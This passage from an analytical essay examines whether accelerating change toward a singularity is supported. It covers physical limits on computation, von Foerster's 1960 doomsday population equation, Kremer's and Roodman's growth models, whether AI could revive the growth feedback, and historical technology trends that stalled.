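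The ceiling on complexity is so high because it takes about 2ⁿ⁺¹ real numbers to specify a state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, while a gate that acts on two qubits has at most 15 adjustable settings. Almost every state therefore needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹/15 gates, and known methods can prepare any state with a number of gates roughly proportional to 2ⁿ.

At a billion gates per second, applying the minimum number of gates would take about 42 hours for 50 qubits and nearly 10⁷³ years for 300 qubits. Complexity can therefore keep growing for much longer than the current age of the universe, and physics does not require every kind of complexity to peak early.

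But this growth is linear, so it doesn't accelerate. It also has little to do with usefulness. In practice, a state near the ceiling can't be told from a random one, and preparing it need not solve a problem anyone cares about.

### How many doublings are left?

The complexity that matters most to singularity writers is the capacity to compute, and physicists have estimated its limits. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that could run every step backwards would in principle avoid most of the heat.

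A limit on computing speed is harder to avoid. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd started from a quantum rule that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's E = mc². A computer that could use all of that energy would resemble a large thermonuclear explosion and perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

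Suppose that a one-kilogram computer now performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what a good AI chip can do. Computing per kilogram could then improve by a factor of 5.4 × 10³⁵ before reaching the limit, which is about 119 doublings. That would take about 119 years at one doubling a year, or 238 years at one every two years. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the answer changes by only ten doublings. Kurzweil's lower limit of 10⁴² operations per second leaves about 90 doublings.

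Even if a civilisation converted the whole Earth into computers of this kind, it would gain only 82 more doublings.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that any civilisation, anywhere, could process at most about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in its whole future. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy. The accelerating expansion also gives empty space a tiny temperature, which by Landauer's rule sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. Starting from a single bit and doubling every 18 months, a civilisation would reach the limit after 399 doublings, or about 600 years. The calculation assumes that the expansion will keep accelerating.

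These limits rule out endless exponential growth in computing, unless some of the physics is wrong. But one doubling a year from 2026 to 2045 would use up only 19 of the 119 doublings.

### Smart's reply: denser computers

Smart's answer to the limits on expansion, in *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), is that advanced civilisations turn to ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers instead of spreading across the galaxy, and finally live in something like a black hole. He calls black holes ideal devices for computing and harvesting energy, and speculates that they may also produce new universes. The hypothesis extends his earlier idea of STEM compression.

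The best evidence for compression is the history of computer hardware, where miniaturisation is well documented. Smart also uses Chaisson's figures for the rest of cosmic history, but these measure how much energy passes through a kilogram of matter, not how much computing that energy does. They therefore can't show that stars, cells and brains form a series of increasingly efficient computers.

Making a computer denser does not remove its speed limit either. Lloyd's maximum speed depends on the computer's energy, not its size. If his one-kilogram computer were squeezed into a black hole, it could still perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and its maximum memory would fall from about 10³¹ bits to about 4 × 10¹⁶. Signals would cross it much faster, which helps when each step of a calculation depends on the last. But a black hole of that mass would evaporate in less than a billionth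 of a second. A heavier one would last far longer, though nobody knows how to program a black hole or read the answer.

Smart offers the apparent absence of alien civilisations as further evidence, since civilisations that had withdrawn into black holes would be hard to see. But we would also see none if civilisations soon destroyed themselves or if intelligent life was extremely rare, two explanations that Quanta Magazine also mentions. To distinguish his explanation from these, Smart proposes looking for stray radio signals from young civilisations. He expects sensitive enough telescopes to detect these signals, and expects them to stop reliably as each civilisation turns inwards. Astronomers have not yet confirmed a signal from any alien civilisation.

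## Why did world population and output stop accelerating?

World population is the clearest case of a long acceleration that ended. Its growth rate rose, with interruptions, for thousands of years, peaked in the late 1960s and has since fallen by about half. Growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of famine or physical limits on further doublings. World output has also fallen behind its old trend, though researchers disagree about whether it ever followed a single trend.

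### The doomsday equation

The best-known formula for this acceleration comes from *Doomsday*, an article in *Science* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two student co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s.

They began with dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is births minus deaths per person per year. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, which gives an S-curve. Such a curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and his students assumed the opposite about humans. People can communicate, so they can join forces against nature, and a larger population may keep its members safer and better fed. They therefore let a rise with N, as a = a₀N^(1/k), which gives

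N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

The estimates fitted best with K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, the date at which N becomes infinite. The typical deviation was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, this is almost exactly hyperbolic growth, and population doubles whenever half the time left before t₀ has passed. (The article puts the doubling time at 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

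The next table compares the formula's values with actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the later ones are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

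The formula's predictions of world population were too low for thirty years. By 2000 its prediction was about a tenth too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

Writers disagree about when the equation failed. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says it last held in 1960, the year it was published. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says it was right until the 1990s. Alexander is closer on the growth rate, and Shendruk is closer on total population. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the equation required only about 1.5% to 1.7%, so it moved further ahead of the predicted total. Growth then slowed to 1.8% in the 1980s while the required rate passed 2%, but the predicted total did not catch up with the actual one until the 1990s.

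The formula would have failed even if nobody had wanted smaller families. For 2020, it implied that population would double in about three and a half years. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of humanity, so each would have had to bear about four children in that time.

Von Foerster and his students argued that their forecast needed little extrapolation because it went only 4% beyond the period covered by their data. That figure is correct for time, but it understates how much growth they were extrapolating. On their curve, population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and it would have had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years. The curve's good fit over the first five doublings is therefore weak evidence that it would hold for the next ten.

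Milestone charts place the moment of infinite change at whatever date someone draws them, but this objection does not apply to the population data of von Foerster and colleagues. They claimed that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the predicted date, though wrong, depended on the population figures and not just on when someone calculated it.

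### What was serious and what was a joke?

The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. The fitted date fell in mid-November, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so any day between 2021 and 2032 would have been about as well supported. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The article also runs the formula backwards and places a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

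Von Foerster and his students argued seriously for population control. Followers of the economist Thomas Malthus expected famine, disease or war to check population growth. Von Foerster and his students replied that technology had kept pace with population for two thousand years, through several technological revolutions, and would probably do so for a few more generations. They concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." If nature was not going to stop the growth, people would have to. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would work like a thermostat to keep population at a chosen level. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

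In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) searched von Foerster's papers for what he intended by the article. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician and had a deadpan manner, never explained it. When *Science* sent him a reader's letter about the article, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he hurriedly revised after learning that the letter was also a joke.

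The article leaves unclear whether the peoplo-stat would have relied on birth control or coercion, but a letter in the archive offers a clue. In November 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon stop being a problem if women could have only the children they wanted. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had.

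Luis Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) responds to Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, published in *Science* the same year. Rocha says Birchenall credits the modelling and describes its early success and eventual failure, but overlooks the humour. Rocha discussed the original "doomsday" article with von Foerster, and recalls that von Foerster wanted to show, tongue in cheek, that people should act on population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

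Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the article recommended having fewer children. The global birth rate has fallen by roughly half since 1960, as Shendruk notes, which is about the reduction the article proposed. No worldwide control mechanism caused this, although some governments, notably China's, used coercion. Population has still kept growing because people live longer and the large generations born earlier have had children. It is now about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), and demographers in dozens of countries worry more about low birth rates than about crowding.

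### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his students assumed that larger populations grow faster, but they were vague about why. The economist Michael Kremer supplied an explicit mechanism, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

In the simplest version of the model, let A be the level of technology and p the population, with a fixed amount of land. Output is Ap^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is therefore Ap^(α−1). Kremer makes two assumptions:

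- Population adjusts until income per person reaches the level ȳ at which births and deaths balance. This gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
- Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology's growth rate is therefore gp, where g measures how inventive each person is.

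Together these make the growth rate of population equal to gp/(1 − α). A population twice as large has twice the growth rate, so growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Around AD 1, with 170 million people, population grew by about 0.06% a year. After 1500, with 425 million, it grew by 0.25%, and after 1900, with 1.6 billion, by 0.83%. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with more land, and so more people initially, progressed faster.

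Separate evidence supports the assumption about food. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500. They found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

Kremer also considered an alternative, closer to Kurzweil's picture, in which technology speeds up regardless of population. To reproduce the history of population, technology's growth rate would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level, so one doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Kremer estimated that technology had doubled since the Second World War without any such effect. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century and certainly did not rise by that much again in the twentieth. This evidence doesn't rule out a weaker feedback from technology to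 itself that yields steady exponential growth. But it suggests that the growing number of people drove the long acceleration of population, which makes that acceleration poor support for a law of accelerating returns.

### How prosperity broke the loop

The simple model never slows down. Kremer's fuller version does, because population takes time to respond to better technology.

If α is two-thirds, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person constant. When technology improved by 0.1% a year, population could easily grow by 0.3%. But once technology improves by 1% a year, population would have to grow by 3%. World population has never grown that fast, so income per person rises.

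At low incomes, a little more money helps more children survive, but at higher incomes parents tend to have fewer children. Kremer cites several proposed reasons, including that higher wages increase the income parents, especially women, give up to raise children, and that parents invest more in education. Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. Once it reaches most of the world, extra output no longer leads to more people, which ends the feedback loop between output and population.

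If each billion people still added half a percentage point to the annual growth rate, today's population would be growing by more than 4% a year instead of about 1%.

Kremer wrote a quarter of a century after the peak and built the fall in birth rates into his model from existing evidence, so he did not predict it. But his account shows that an acceleration can end without approaching a ceiling. Modis would look for a limit that population was nearing, whereas Kremer's model has no such limit. In it, the acceleration ends because it makes people rich enough that they have fewer children.

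### Did world output stop accelerating too?

A defender of accelerating change could reply that population is the wrong measure. A rich society can produce more with fewer people, so perhaps output stayed on its earlier accelerating trend after population stopped accelerating.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the economist David Roodman (2020) fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of gross world product, the total value of everything people produce, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. When he simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he ran the model forward from 2019, half of the simulations reached infinity by 2047, plus or minus 16 years.

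Like Ord, Roodman points out that output cannot become infinite because real innovations take time to spread. Even so, the simpler curve he drew towards 2047, without random shocks, has output rising from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037. That would take average growth of about 11% a year, far above anything the world economy has achieved since 2019.

He also tested the model's predictions by fitting it only to data from before each date, then checking where actual output fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four results since 1990 were low. A single curve therefore understates growth in the nineteenth century and overstates it in recent decades.

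When growth stopped accelerating depends on whose output we measure. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, so acceleration there ended in the nineteenth century. World output accelerated for longer, partly because poorer countries were catching up. Alexander finds that its doubling time stopped shrinking around 1960. He describes growth since then as a "constant, boring 2%", which is too low for the world as a whole. In Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year, but the doubling time no longer shrinks at either rate.

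Davidson argues that the demographic transition explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth since. The mechanism is in a second formula in Kremer's article: if each new idea makes the next one somewhat harder to find, a population growing at a constant rate produces technology that also grows at a constant rate. Technological growth can then speed up only if population growth does, and population growth stopped speeding up in the 1960s.

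### One curve or several eras?

This explanation depends on growth having accelerated smoothly until the demographic transition interrupted it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that figures for most of the period before about 1500 are too unreliable to show whether growth rose steadily or stayed slow until a few large changes, above all the Industrial Revolution.

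The disagreement between sources supports him. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people at the time of Christ, while Kremer's table has 170 million in AD 1. A typical deviation of 7% from one set of estimates is much less impressive when another set differs by almost a factor of two. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures Kremer and many others use, defended their estimates for early periods by joking that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky".

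Estimates of early output add almost no information beyond the population estimates. Roodman calculated output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Most people lived close to that level until about 1800, so the output curve until then is largely the population curve expressed in dollars.

Kremer gives two reasons to think that bad data did not create his result. First, if an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly. He found the opposite. Second, McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population rose after major inventions and then levelled off, so any guesses they made would not have favoured smooth acceleration. These are good arguments against bias, but they don't show that the figures are precise enough to tell a smooth curve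 from a series of steps.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the human economy has gone through three eras, each with roughly steady exponential growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. In his account, the growth rate rises during the transition from one era to the next and then levels off.

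On this view, growth could stop accelerating in 1960 without anything going wrong, because steady growth is normal for an industrial economy. Hanson allows that growth could speed up again. The last two transitions made the economy grow roughly 280 and 60 times faster, so a third of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two transitions are very little evidence that a third will happen, and we can't use them to predict when it would.

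Alexander, by contrast, draws on conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that the Industrial Revolution did not break the trend in total output. In his account, technology had been improving faster and faster, and around that time its growth rate passed the fastest rate at which population could grow, so the gains began to make people richer instead of more numerous. Alexander admits that this depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye. Roodman's more formal test found that nineteenth-century growth was well above what the earlier trend implied, which is evidence against Alexander's view.

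The best data, which start around 1800, show a burst of growth followed by a steadier rate. This could be a new era or the last stage of hyperbolic growth that falling birth rates cut short. To tell which, we would need to know whether growth was already accelerating between, say, 5000 BCE and 1500 CE, but the figures for that period are the least reliable.

### Could AI restore the feedback?

If the acceleration ended because extra output stopped producing extra people, it could resume once output can produce researchers another way. Alexander describes industrial machinery as a partial replacement for the missing population. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, but "tractors can't invent things", so machines raised output without adding inventors. AI could both raise output and invent things. A society could buy computers, run AI researchers on them, and use their discoveries to earn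 money for more computers.

In Roodman's model, growth can accelerate when investment raises every input, including labour and technology. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well makes it four times its original size. The economy can then invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six. This tripling multiplies output by nine, to 36, a faster increase than the fourfold one before it. If technology or labour instead grows at a fixed rate that investment cannot change, as in Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth need not accelerate. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for acceleration to resume.

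If this reply is right, a singularity is still possible, but the acceleration has not been unbroken. The old feedback failed, and a singularity would depend on a new one that has yet to begin.

It also assumes that AI can take over all or nearly all the work of making discoveries. If some essential part still needs human judgement, manual work or permission, the number of people available for that part will limit the rest. Society also has to reinvest enough of the gains in research, which it may not choose to do, just as richer parents did not choose to have more children.

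Alexander himself adds another condition, that the computing power available for research in a given field must increase with the amount of money people have. Kremer's numbers give a rough idea of how much it must increase. His general equation for new ideas is dA/dt = gR^ψA^φ, where A is the level of technology and R is the number of people looking for ideas. From long-run population history and modern growth rates, he estimates ψ at 6/5 and φ at 2/5. If R stays constant, each doubling of technology lowers its growth rate by about a third. If AI systems do the research and R grows as A^m, the right-hand side becomes proportional to A^(1.2m + 0.4). Growth is hyperbolic only if that exponent is greater than 1, so m must exceed one half. Each doubling of technology would then have to increase the number of AI researchers by at least 41%. This threshold is rough because Kremer's values come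 from a few broad facts about human inventors, and a lower φ would raise it.

The result also depends on how much better AI becomes at improving AI. In Kendiukhov (2020), *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it matches them and takes over their work. If AI's growth rate is then proportional to its intelligence, growth becomes hyperbolic. If intelligence is measured by processor speed, doubles every 18 months under human engineers, and starts at a hundredth of the human level, AI catches up in about ten years and its intelligence becomes infinite a little over two years later. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, growth is doubly exponential and intelligence never becomes infinite. Kendiukhov notes that the trend during the human-led stage cannot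 be used to tell which relationship will hold, because both can fit it.

Even if the feedback loop were restored, growth could run into other limits. When Roodman added to his model natural resources that the economy uses up faster than sunlight can renew them, output rose explosively and then collapsed. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, since the simulated economy, unlike a real one, could not adapt as resources ran short.

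## Which technologies sped up and then stalled?

People were extrapolating accelerating curves long before Kurzweil, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts. Several famous curves flattened, some within a decade of the forecast, often for reasons that had little to do with physical limits.

### Coal power and the end of thought

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, the historian Henry Adams estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Ocean steamers seemed to fit this trend. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He concluded that Americans who lived to the year 2000 would know how to control "unlimited power".

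A fixed doubling time of ten years is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration in Adams's law came from longer doubling times in earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and wrote that theory "may assume what it likes".

Henry Adams's 1909 essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", later printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divides history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would last until 1917, and a final "ethereal" phase would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025. Adams thought that either a long stationary period or human control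 of cosmic forces might follow.

The square-root rule gives different dates depending on the unit of time. Three hundred years is three centuries, and the square root of three is about 1.7, so a historian who counted in centuries would have ended the electric phase in 2073. One who counted in months would have ended it in 1905. The rule also sets no end to history, and Adams reached one only because he stopped after four phases. Repeated square roots of 300 give 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and so on towards 1, so every phase lasts at least a year and there can be infinitely many.

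If power had kept doubling every decade, it would have grown about a thousandfold in the twentieth century. World energy use grew only about tenfold. Even if the useful work from each unit of energy also tripled, total useful work grew only about thirtyfold. Growth in coal slowed sharply after 1913, as wars and the Depression cut demand and oil replaced coal in ships and vehicles. The liner *United States*, launched in 1951, had about 240,000 horsepower, less than a third of what Adams's rule implies, and it soon lost its passengers to jet aircraft.

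### Infinite speed by 1982

In a 1961 article, excerpted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described a curve of top speeds that US Air Force researchers had drawn in 1953. The curve ran from a person on foot, at 10 miles per hour, through horses and trains to aircraft, which reached 500 mph in the late 1930s and broke the sound barrier in 1947. Stine wrote that the researchers used the curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. Stine then extended the curve and found that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

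Stine had already considered the objection that growth levels off. He wrote that each kind of vehicle had reached its practical limit, but a new kind had always replaced it. Kurzweil later made the same argument using stacked S-curves. Stine did not know what would replace the rocket, but he expected a breakthrough because the curve could not continue without one.

The top speed of human travel rose quickly and then stalled. The crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 mph in May 1969, about 35 times as fast as the first supersonic flight 22 years earlier, and nobody has traveled faster since. The Artemis II astronauts came close in April 2026, when they returned from the Moon at about 24,664 mph, according to collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026). NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* gives 29,839 mph, which would have broken the record. That figure seems to have been calculated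 by multiplying the capsule's displayed speed, 38.89 times the speed of sound, by the speed of sound at sea level. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air where the capsule reached its top speed, so this conversion overstates the speed.

The two records are so close because a capsule returning from the Moon arrives at just under the Earth's escape velocity, about 25,000 mph. To go much faster, a crew would have to return from farther away or burn much more fuel. A rocket's gain in speed is v ln(M/m), where v is the speed of its exhaust, M its mass with fuel and m its mass without. The best chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so each further gain of that size multiplies the starting mass by about 2.7. There was also little demand, since no government sent a crew back to the Moon for more than fifty years after 1972. Uncrewed probes have kept setting records,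 but the fastest, the Parker Solar Probe, is less than three times as fast as Helios 2 was in 1976.

Passenger travel stalled earlier. Airliners now fly at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 of 1958, although airlines once expected to switch to supersonic aircraft. Sixteen airlines held options on 74 Concordes, according to American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST*, and 26 took options on Boeing's larger rival, according to the magazine Airways. Congress cancelled the Boeing project in March 1971 as costs rose and people protested about noise. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, flying from 1976 to 2003. Aviation Week describes them as never economically viable on a large scale.

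Regulation made the market for supersonic passenger travel smaller. The Federal Aviation Administration banned supersonic passenger flights over the United States in 1973 because of noise, and in June 2026 it proposed to replace the ban with a noise limit (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). The final standards are due by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). If supersonic travel stays rare once quiet enough aircraft can legally fly over land, cost was probably a bigger obstacle than regulation.

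Singularity writers knew about Stine's mistake. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, recommended the article to anyone who puts dates on predictions, because it contained many of the ideas behind the singularity and showed how badly simple extrapolation could fail. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, called the trend curves "totally bogus" because they joined the histories of four or five unrelated things. He still expected a singularity, and had suggested in an earlier post that a plausible future might resemble Stine's projections given another 50 or 100 years. But the curve was Stine's only reason for expecting infinite speed, so anyone proposing a later date would need a separate argument.

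### Nuclear power

World nuclear capacity grew from less than 1 gigawatt in 1960 to more than 100 in the late 1970s. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but only 104 were running by then. The turning point came around 1974, and utilities later cancelled every American reactor they ordered from then until the end of the decade.

Nuclear power stalled partly because electricity use grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock. Rising costs also contributed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) show in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the price of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled over the decades after the first commercial plant opened in 1956, and that for several decades forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. High interest rates made long projects expensive, and regulators changed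 the safety rules during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that reactor construction costs had risen much less in some other countries and had fallen in South Korea, so the increases were not physically inevitable. Even so, the world's reactors produced about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006.

### Processor clock speed

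A processor's clock speed is the number of timing pulses per second that pace its work. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz (million pulses per second) in 1971. By 1990 Intel had reached 33 megahertz, a 45-fold rise in about 19 years. By late 2000 it had reached 1,500 megahertz, another 45-fold rise in just over ten years. In its 2001 roadmap, the semiconductor industry projected about 11,500 megahertz by 2010. Instead, Intel reached 3,800 megahertz in 2004 and cancelled a planned 4,000-megahertz chip that autumn. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor ran at 6,200 megahertz in short bursts.

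The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors did not overheat. If engineers made a transistor 1.4 times smaller in each direction, they could divide C and V by 1.4 and multiply f by 1.4. This halved both the transistor's power and its area, so the heat from each square millimetre stayed the same.

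By about 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because at low voltages transistors leak too much current even when switched off. With voltage fixed, the fall in capacitance and the rise in clock speed cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before in half the space. Heat per square millimetre then doubles with every generation unless the clock speed stops rising.

This physical limit applied to only one way of computing faster. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. The world's fastest supercomputer performed about 281 trillion operations per second in 2005 and 1.7 million trillion in 2024, roughly 6,000 times as many, while the clock speed of its main processors rose only from 700 to 1,800 megahertz. The newer machine cost several times as much, but that explains only a small part of the gain.

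Adding processors helps only with work that programmers can divide. If a tenth of a program's work has to be done one step after another, no number of processors can make the whole program more than ten times faster. Some users therefore did experience a stall, although it barely shows on Kurzweil's chart of calculations per dollar.

### Drug discovery

New drugs became more expensive to develop even as the tools for discovering them improved. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this pattern Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" in Moore's law backwards. Over the same period, chemists learned to make and test far more molecules, and DNA sequencing became much faster.

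Those tools had encouraged confident forecasts. When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, Francis Collins, who led the American effort, expected medical treatment to change completely in perhaps 15 or 20 years. The number of new drugs approved each year fell over most of the following decade.

Regulation explains part of the long decline. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and annual approvals dropped by more than half. But research productivity was already falling and kept falling for decades. Scannell and colleagues put much of the blame on competition from old drugs. A new drug has to improve on every cheap and effective one already available, so each success makes the next harder. They also blamed companies for adding staff and equipment without much evidence that it would help.

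The decline seems to have ended around 2010. In 2020, Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues credited the improvement partly to better genetic evidence about which molecules in the body to target. If they are right, genomics did help, but later and much less dramatically than its supporters had expected.

### Price on the growth of science

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale University, argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science as a whole could not keep growing exponentially. He estimated that the numbers of scientists and scientific papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries. Another hundredfold rise, he calculated, would produce more scientists than people. At those rates, such a rise would take 66 to 100 years, so growth had to slow within a century, and Price thought it was already slowing.

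He was right about American spending almost immediately. Research and development rose from about 1.4% of the US economy in 1953 to 2.8% in 1964, but had reached only about 3.4% by 2022. The world's output of papers has not levelled off. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it had grown by about 4% a year over the long run, doubling every 17 years. Many of the newer papers come from countries such as China that did little research in 1963, so growth could continue after the United States had approached a ceiling.

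Price's argument is stronger than an S-curve fitted to past data because he identified what would run out. But it implies a limit on the number of scientists and papers, not on what each scientist can discover. It would also apply less directly if machines did most of the research.

### What stopped these trends?

| Trend | Turning point | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power from coal | about 1913 | Weak demand | Competition from oil |
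| Crewed speed record | 1969 | Weak demand | Physical limits of rockets |
| Airliner speed | 1970s | Cost | Regulation |
| US nuclear power | about 1974 | Cost | Weak demand, regulation |
| Clock speed | about 2004 | Physical limits | Cost of cooling |
| New drugs per research dollar | falling by the 1950s | Cost of improving on old drugs | Regulation |
| US research spending as a share of the economy | 1964 | Competition for money | None needed |

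Some of these judgements are debatable, since a government that spends less on space travel is responding to cost as well as demand. But physical limits were the main cause of the stall in only one case. This is a problem for Kurzweil's account, in which progress makes a technology more cost-effective and so attracts more money. Concorde and American reactors became technically better even as investors and governments lost interest.

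A defender of accelerating change can answer that the money moved to more promising technologies, especially computing. Video calls have replaced some of the trips that people might have taken on supersonic airliners. This answer supports the claim that information technology has kept progressing, but it also means that progress elsewhere can stop for decades.

### Trends that critics declared finished too early

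Technologies that stalled are easy to list, but so are trends that continued after people declared them over. *MIT Technology Review* published "Moore's Law Is Dead. Now What?" in 2016, when Nvidia's largest data-centre chip had about 15 billion transistors. Its 2024 successor had 208 billion, a doubling about every two years. The newer product joins two chips, though, and counting only one of them lengthens the doubling time to nearly three years. Moore's law had also slowed before without stopping. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the doubling time lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years.

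Solar panels seemed to stall in the 2000s, when silicon shortages raised their price. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) to 82 cents in 2013. They expected it to keep falling by about 10% a year, which implies roughly 15 cents by 2030. Panels were already selling for about 10 cents per watt on the world market in 2024.

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a thousandfold in the four years to late 2011, then only halved by early 2015, from about $7,700 to $4,000. By the end of 2015 it had dropped to about $1,250. A few flat years are therefore weak evidence that a trend is over. The top speed of crewed vehicles and the clock speed of processors have been nearly flat for much longer, about 57 and 20 years respectively.

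### Tests across many technologies

A fairer test needs a sample that nobody chose for its outcome. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The researchers used all the data they could find that covered both cost and production for at least ten years. For each past year, they fitted the laws to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

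Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was nearly as accurate. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the two laws are usually wrong by similar amounts and in the same direction.

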